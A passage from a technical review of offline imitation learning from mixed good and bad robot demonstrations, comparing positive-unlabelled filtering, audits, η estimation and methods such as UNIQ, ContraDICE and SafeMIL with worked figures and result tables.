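Relabelling improved the selection on the other robots as well as the ant, but by different amounts. The share of presumed good pairs that really were good rose from 43% to 92% on Walker2d and from 74% to almost 100% on HalfCheetah, but only from 79% to 88% on the swimmer. On the swimmer, relabelling also lost 363 of the 3,000 good pairs, all of which the initial scorer had accepted.

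The second term has the flaw that Xu and Denil identified in GAIL, because it counts all of the learner's behaviour as bad. Pan and colleagues say that the scorer becomes less reliable as the learner approaches the good policy, which is why they need the stopping rule described earlier. Once relabelling stops, the presumed good pairs stay fixed and serve much the same purpose as GAIL's expert data. An obvious experiment would be to replace the penalty with a PU loss, though this would bring back the problem of a rising η.

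Like UID, the method benefits when the learner's early behaviour resembles the bad demonstrations. All the bad pairs came from an early version of the policy that later supplied the good ones, and the learner trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The learner's first attempts may therefore have been unusually useful as examples of what to reject.

Even a perfect scorer doesn't guarantee a good policy. Pan and colleagues prove that the learner recovers the good policy if no other policy can earn more by concentrating on a few high-scoring pairs, but they say that this condition can fail. In the original maze example, weighted cloning keeps the good walkers' mix of forward and sideways steps. A learner that maximises its reward would avoid sideways steps, which score lower, unless they led to more forward steps later.

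Updating the scorer can limit such behaviour, because the penalty lowers the scores of whatever the learner overdoes, but the learner's goal then keeps changing. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (2023) describes this difficulty with a reward model trained on practice data as they arrived. On a task where a robot hand moves an object, the model did poorly without regularisation, possibly because it overfitted. Resetting it at intervals helped, but each reset suddenly changes the learner's goal.

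## Checking the scores and adding examples of bad behaviour

Users of any of these methods need to know how often its scores are wrong. *Recall* is the share of good behaviour that a filter keeps, and *precision* is the share of the kept behaviour that is good. If the labelled-at-random assumption holds, we can estimate recall from held-out clean runs, but not precision, because that also depends on how much bad behaviour the filter keeps.

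Suppose U contains 1,000 runs, of which 200 are good.

| Filter | Good runs kept | Bad runs kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 200 | 800 | 100% | 20% |
| Useful filter | 180 | 40 | 90% | 82% |

A filter that accepts every run gets a perfect score on a test that uses only clean runs. Such a test also measures recall imprecisely when C is small. If a filter accepts all five held-out clean runs, its true recall could still be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level.

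The share of U that the filter keeps supplies some of the missing information, because precision equals η times recall divided by that share. For the useful filter, precision is 0.2 × 0.9/0.22, or 82%. Two filters' precisions can be compared without knowing η, since it multiplies both equally, but calculating either one requires η. Wrongly assuming that η was 0.1 would give the useful filter a precision of 41%.

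### Choosing a model without labelled failures

In their positive-unlabelled benchmark, Wang and colleagues note that many researchers use validation data with labelled negatives to tune their methods or decide when to stop training. They recommend two measures that need only clean and unlabelled data.

*Proxy accuracy* is 2η times recall plus the share of U that the classifier rejects. On average it equals the true accuracy plus η, so the classifier with the highest expected proxy accuracy is also the most accurate. The useful filter scores 0.36 + 0.78 = 1.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of 94%. The filter that keeps everything scores 0.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of 20%.

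A wrong η can make proxy accuracy favour the less accurate filter. Suppose a strict filter keeps 120 good runs and 8 bad ones, while a loose filter keeps 190 good and 96 bad. The strict filter is more accurate, at 91.2% against 89.4%, and it also has the higher proxy accuracy at the true η of 0.2. At an assumed η of 0.3, the loose filter has the higher proxy accuracy, at 1.28 against 1.23.

*Proxy AUC* is the probability that a random clean example scores higher than a random unlabelled one. It equals (1−η) times the true AUC plus η/2, so you can compare two scorers without knowing η. But when 80% of U is good, a 10-point gap in true AUC becomes a 2-point gap in proxy AUC, which sampling error can easily hide when the clean set is small. AUC measures only the ranking, so it can't help you choose a threshold.

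Both measures fail if the clean set is a biased sample. In the obstacle example, 90% of clean moves went left, but only half of good moves did. A classifier that accepts only left moves appears 98% accurate, although its true accuracy is 82%. A classifier that accepts both directions has a true accuracy of 84% but appears 14 points worse than the left-only one.

### How researchers chose their settings

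DWBC fixed η at 0.5. The dataset sizes that Xu and colleagues list show that this was too high in all 24 tasks that combined expert runs with poor ones. The share of expert steps in U ranged from about 0.3% in one HalfCheetah task to 31% in one Walker2d task. DWBC still did well on many of these tasks, so it didn't need an accurate η there.

The same experiments used true rewards to build the datasets, but Xu and colleagues averaged the last ten evaluations of each run rather than using the rewards to pick the best point in training. Other results relied on information that an offline user would lack. For example, GiB used trial runs to set how many segments to drop, and PUBC used rewards to select its seeds.

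A method's performance can depend heavily on its settings. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* introduces ContraDICE, which clones data with weights that depend on a temperature β. On Hopper with random and expert data, it scored 7.9 at β = 10 and 94.4 at β = 30. On HalfCheetah, it scored 2.2 at β = 10 and 83.2 at β = 15. The paper concludes that β needs little tuning because performance is steady over a wide range, but a user without rewards to measure performance wouldn't know where that range begins.

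### Ranking trained policies with a discriminator

Xu and colleagues suggest using DWBC's discriminator to choose between trained policies without running them. The discriminator takes log π(a|s) as an input, so it can score the clean state-action pairs using each policy's log-probabilities. The average score is used to estimate that policy's quality.

They tested this on the hopper, Walker2d and the robot-hand pen task. In each environment, they trained three methods on three datasets, which gave nine policies. They plotted each policy's average score against its true return and reported that the scores ordered almost every pair of policies correctly. This is encouraging because random scores would order only about half of the 36 pairs correctly, but the paper gives no rank correlation.

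The test shows less about the discriminator than it seems to, because the states and actions are the same for every candidate and only the probabilities each policy gives to the clean actions can affect its score. A user could get similar information by computing the average log-probability of held-out clean actions, but Xu and colleagues don't compare the two methods. They also ran the test on the clean data that the policies had trained on, which could favour a policy that memorised it.

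Neither method can show how a policy behaves in states that clean demonstrators never visit. Two policies that agree on the main route get the same score even if only one can leave the side room. The nine policies also came from different methods and datasets. A user is more likely to choose between several thresholds for one method, and the resulting policies could be much harder to rank.

### What a small audit buys

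An audit avoids most of these problems. Somebody draws a random sample of the accepted items and judges whether each one is good. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for precision when 80% of the sample is good.

| Items checked | Good items found | Interval for precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

If all 50 labelled items are good, the filter's precision is probably at least 94%. Fifty labels are enough to recognise a very bad filter, but too few to choose between filters with precisions of 80% and 85%.

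Checking only the items on which two filters disagree is more efficient. The loose filter above accepts 158 runs that the strict one rejects, and 44% of them are good. A sample of 50 would estimate that share to within about 14 percentage points, which helps the user decide whether to keep the extra runs.

Rejected items need an audit too, because a missing style or a rare recovery would turn up among them. Recall is harder to estimate precisely this way. Suppose the useful filter rejected 780 runs, and 1 of 50 sampled rejects is good. The filter could then have missed anywhere from about 3 to 82 good runs, so its recall could be as low as 69%.

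These intervals assume independent items, so 50 steps should come from 50 different runs. The auditor has to judge whether the action was right, not whether it looks like the clean set. Auditors can't catch mistakes they would make themselves.

### Known bad examples in the loss

The items an audit rejects are also labelled failures that a learner can train on. Wang and colleagues, citing Sakai and colleagues (2017), say that having some negative data lets a learner use ordinary supervised methods, which can greatly improve performance.

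Let B be a set of known bad pairs. If B is a random sample of all bad behaviour, the average loss over B estimates the same quantity that the PU loss obtains by subtraction. A learner can combine the two estimates with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_C[-\log d]+(1-\lambda)(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_B[-\log(1-d)]+\lambda\left\{\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-d)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_C[-\log(1-d)]\right\}.$$

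This is the PU loss at λ = 1 and the ordinary supervised loss on good and bad examples at λ = 0. The subtraction remains for any λ above 0, so the loss still has no lower bound and a flexible network still needs the floor at zero.

A random sample of bad behaviour also solves the problem of estimating η. Rearranging the mixture equation gives

$$\eta=\frac{u-b}{c-b}$$

for any behaviour that is more common in one group than the other. In the overlapping maze, forward steps make up 20% of U, 10% of bad moves and 60% of good ones. This gives η = 0.1/0.5, the true value of 0.2, where estimators without bad examples return 1/3.

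### UNIQ: learning what to avoid

Some learners have bad examples and no clean set. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, start from a small set of undesirable runs and a large unlabelled mixture. Most imitation methods make the learner's behaviour as similar as possible to the demonstrations. UNIQ makes it as different as possible from the bad ones:

1. Two classifiers estimate b/u, which measures how much more often each pair occurs in the bad set than in U.
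2. A network Q(s,a) learns the long-term value of each action.
3. The policy clones U, giving more weight to actions with high values for their state.

The second step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_U\left[\frac{b}{u}\,r_Q\right]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\left[V_Q\right]+\mathbb{E}_U\left[\psi(r_Q)\right].$$

V_Q is the value of a state, γ is the discount on future rewards, and r_Q = Q(s,a) − γV_Q(s′) is the reward implied by the values of an action and the next state s′. The first term lowers the reward for behaviour typical of the bad set, and the second raises the value of the starting states. The function ψ regularises the rewards.

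The main tests used simulated robots that reach goals or press buttons and incur a cost for unsafe behaviour such as collisions. Each unlabelled set contained 1,600 runs from an unsafe policy and a varying number from a safe one. The table shows the results with 400 safe runs. Hoang and colleagues adapted DWBC to learn from the bad set. The last column gives the results for a policy cloned from safe runs only.

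| Task (cost limit) | Adapted DWBC: return, cost | UNIQ: return, cost | Safe runs only: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals (25) | 26.9, 45.8 | 23.4, 27.1 | 25.9, 26.0 |
| Car, goals (25) | 32.8, 47.4 | 27.9, 31.0 | 26.2, 23.6 |
| Point robot, buttons (25) | 28.3, 113.2 | 10.3, 19.1 | 16.4, 29.1 |
| Car, buttons (50) | 18.7, 178.0 | 5.1, 65.8 | 4.4, 56.7 |

Among the six methods that learned from the mixed data, UNIQ had the lowest cost in all 12 combinations of task and safe share. It met the cost limit in 5 of them, and DWBC met it in none.

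UNIQ's low return on the point robot's button task suggests a weakness in learning only from what to avoid. UNIQ's return was 10.3, while the safe policy's runs in U averaged 15.6 at a cost of 24.4, just under the limit. This casts doubt on Hoang and colleagues' explanation that avoiding unsafe actions left no high-return options. A robot that does very little also differs from the bad runs, and without a clean set UNIQ has no direct evidence that doing very little is wrong.

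Hoang and colleagues also argue that, in theory, the quality of U doesn't affect the result, because the ratio b/u corrects for it. In practice, UNIQ's cost on this task rose from 12.2 to 55.5 as the safe share of U fell from a half to about 6%. (The main text and the appendix list the safe shares in opposite orders, but the costs fit the appendix.) The policy still has to clone actions from U, so it matters how many of them are safe.

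### ContraDICE: good and bad examples together

ContraDICE uses a clean set, a bad set and unlabelled data. It minimises the learner's distance from the good behaviour minus α times its distance from the bad behaviour, both measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If α is at most 1, the problem is convex, which makes it much easier to solve.

Let p be a pair's frequency in the clean and unlabelled data combined. Two ordinary discriminators estimate the ratios in the score

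$$\Psi=\log\frac{c}{p}-\alpha\log\frac{b}{p}.$$

The method learns long-term values Q from these scores, then applies behaviour cloning to the combined data, weighting each example by e^{Q/β}. In the detailed algorithm, the discriminators score the state that an action leads to, so an action can get credit for returning to a familiar state.

This objective produces a policy that exaggerates the difference between good and bad demonstrators instead of copying the good ones exactly. For a single decision and α below 1, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to (c/b^α)^{1/(1−α)}. With α = 0.5 in the overlapping maze, it goes forward 82% of the time and sideways 18%, while good walkers go forward 60% and sideways 40%. The exaggeration helps if sideways steps are usually mistakes, but hurts if good walkers need them.

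The experiments covered 18 datasets of simulated walking, hand and kitchen tasks. Each had one expert run, 10 or 25 bad runs, and a large unlabelled set with between 1 and 100 further expert runs. Average scores, where 100 is expert level, were:

| Method | Bad runs used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the single expert run | no | 2.9 |
| Cloning the unlabelled data | no | 26.4 |
| Method of Yue and colleagues | no | 32.4 |
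| ContraDICE without bad runs | no | 78.8 |
| Adapted DWBC | yes | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | yes | 94.1 |

Most of ContraDICE's lead over the other methods therefore came from how it uses good and unlabelled data. Adding bad runs raised scores by about 15 points on average, but the gain varied widely. On one task where a robot hand moves an object, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1, while on a door task it was already at expert level without them. α and β differed between datasets, so these scores may be higher than a user with no rewards to tune them with could expect.

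In further tests with different numbers of runs, ContraDICE reached its best performance with one good run and ten bad ones, or with three to five good runs and no bad ones. Two to five bad runs are worth about one good run, according to the study. With more good runs, the method of Yue and colleagues could beat ContraDICE trained without bad runs on the walking tasks, because their method discards irrelevant data, while ContraDICE weights all the data and clones it.

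### SafeMIL: comparing bags of runs

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) also learns from bad and unlabelled runs without a clean set. Many of the unlabelled runs are just as bad as the labelled ones, so the obvious approach of training a network to give each bad run a higher cost than an unlabelled one gets many comparisons wrong.

SafeMIL compares *bags*, which are random groups of K runs. The network gives each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its runs. Training minimises

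$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{score(bad bag)}}}{e^{\text{score(bad bag)}}+e^{\text{score(unlabelled bag)}}},$$

which pushes the bad bag's score above the unlabelled bag's. The policy then clones each unlabelled run with a weight that falls exponentially with its estimated cost.

If 20% of the runs in U are good, a bag of 16 unlabelled runs contains at least one good run 97% of the time. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a bag of 16 bad runs has a higher cost than the unlabelled bag with the same probability, assuming that all bad runs have about the same cost. The guarantee weakens if their costs vary. For example, if good runs have a cost of 10 and bad runs average 200 with a standard deviation of 100, the bad bag has the higher cost only about 84% of the time at K = 16, but more than 99% of the time at K = 128, the size they used.

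The experiments covered six tasks with 50 bad and 200 unlabelled runs. The table shows how much each policy's cost exceeds that of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so lower is better. T-REX is an earlier method that compares single runs.

| Task | Clone all unlabelled | Adapted DWBC | T-REX, weighted cloning | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 14.7 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
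| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 118.4 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 44.6 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling near a boundary | 83.4 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 15.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −15.4 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly safer on the speed-limit tasks, with little or no loss of return. It did much worse than T-REX on the circling task, so comparing bags isn't always better than comparing runs.

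The data were also unusually easy to sort. Burnwal and colleagues defined bad runs as high-return runs in the top quarter of true costs, and good runs as high-return runs in the bottom quarter. The unlabelled set mixed these two groups, so it contained no borderline runs.

### Why adapted DWBC did badly

All three studies compare their method with DWBC, but they adapted it in three different ways. In the table, d is the discriminator's output.

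| Study | What a high d means | Weight of an unlabelled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues | resembles the bad set | (1−d)/d |
| *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* | good-set score minus bad-set score | 1/(1−d) |
| Burnwal and colleagues | resembles the bad set | 1−d |

Only the weight 1−d recovers the good behaviour when the scores are ideal. In the overlapping maze, it gives a policy that goes forward 60% of the time, as good walkers do, while (1−d)/d gives 71%. The remaining formula can't remove bad behaviour, because a pair that is certainly bad has d = 0 − 1 = −1 and so keeps half the weight it would have in ordinary cloning. Clipping d to between 0.1 and 0.9, as in the original DWBC, would raise that weight to 1.11. The score of 9.2 is therefore weak evidence against weighted cloning with bad examples.

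Burnwal and colleagues used the right formula, but their DWBC had higher costs than plain cloning on five of six tasks. Memorisation could explain this, because a discriminator that gives 1 to the 50 bad runs and 0 to everything in U makes every weight equal to 1, which is plain cloning. They used a gradient penalty for another method, SafeDICE, but not for DWBC, although Li and colleagues had found such a penalty decisive for similar methods. They also set the assumed bad share of U to 0.5. If 80% of the moves in the overlapping maze were bad, the policy would still step back 42% of the time with that setting, even with ideal scores.

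### Failures that the bad set doesn't contain

Known failures are rarely a random sample, because people report crashes but not hesitation. Suppose B contains only backward steps, although bad walkers in the overlapping maze also go forward and sideways. With λ = 0.5 in the combined loss, the ideal scores rise from 0.60 to 0.75 for a forward step and from 0.33 to 0.50 for a sideways step. At λ = 0, which ignores U, both would be 1. Keeping the unlabelled term therefore limits the harm from kinds of failure that are missing from B.

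The formula for η can reveal the problem. With this B, it gives 0.33 from forward steps, 0.60 from sideways steps and 0.44 from backward steps. If B were a random sample of bad moves, all three estimates would be 0.2, apart from sampling error. If the estimates disagree by more than that, at least one of the two labelled sets is biased, but the formula doesn't show which.

None of the main experiments tested this case. All three studies took their bad runs from the same sources as the bad part of U, and in ContraDICE the two sets overlapped. Some tasks also had essentially one kind of failure. When a simulated runner had to obey a speed limit, UNIQ reduced its cost to zero with a single bad run, while adapted DWBC had a cost of 823. One recording may be enough to define speeding, but one recording of a dropped cup is unlikely to cover all the ways to drop it. A better test would leave one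 kind of failure out of B and measure how often the policy still fails that way.

### Judging a demonstration by its effect on the policy

Another approach is to score a demonstration by whether the trained policy performs better with it than without it, rather than by how good the demonstration looks. A clumsy run could then score well if it contains a useful recovery, and a perfect run could get little credit if it repeats a hundred others.

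Chen and colleagues describe several related methods, including those of Agia and colleagues (2025) and Dass and colleagues (2025). These methods change the training data after analysing the policy's gradients, trial runs or learning objective. Chen and colleagues say they are effective but need a lot of computation and extensive tuning.

The direct version is to retrain once without each of the 1,010 runs. Plain cloning took Xu and colleagues 52 minutes, so this would take about 36 days on one processor. Measuring the effects would be harder still, because it takes about 4,000 trials of each policy to distinguish a success rate of 72% from one of 70%, and removing a single run may change performance by less than two percentage points.

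Gradients can approximate a demonstration's effect with less computation because they avoid retraining. They give the direction in which the demonstration moves the network's parameters, and a method can check whether moving that way improves performance. But the effect also depends on the rest of the data. If two demonstrations show the same recovery, removing either one changes little, so both may look useless even though the policy needs one of them.

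The method also needs a measure of performance. Trial runs provide one, but a strictly offline learner can't do them. It can compute the loss on held-out clean demonstrations, but this again measures only resemblance to the clean set.
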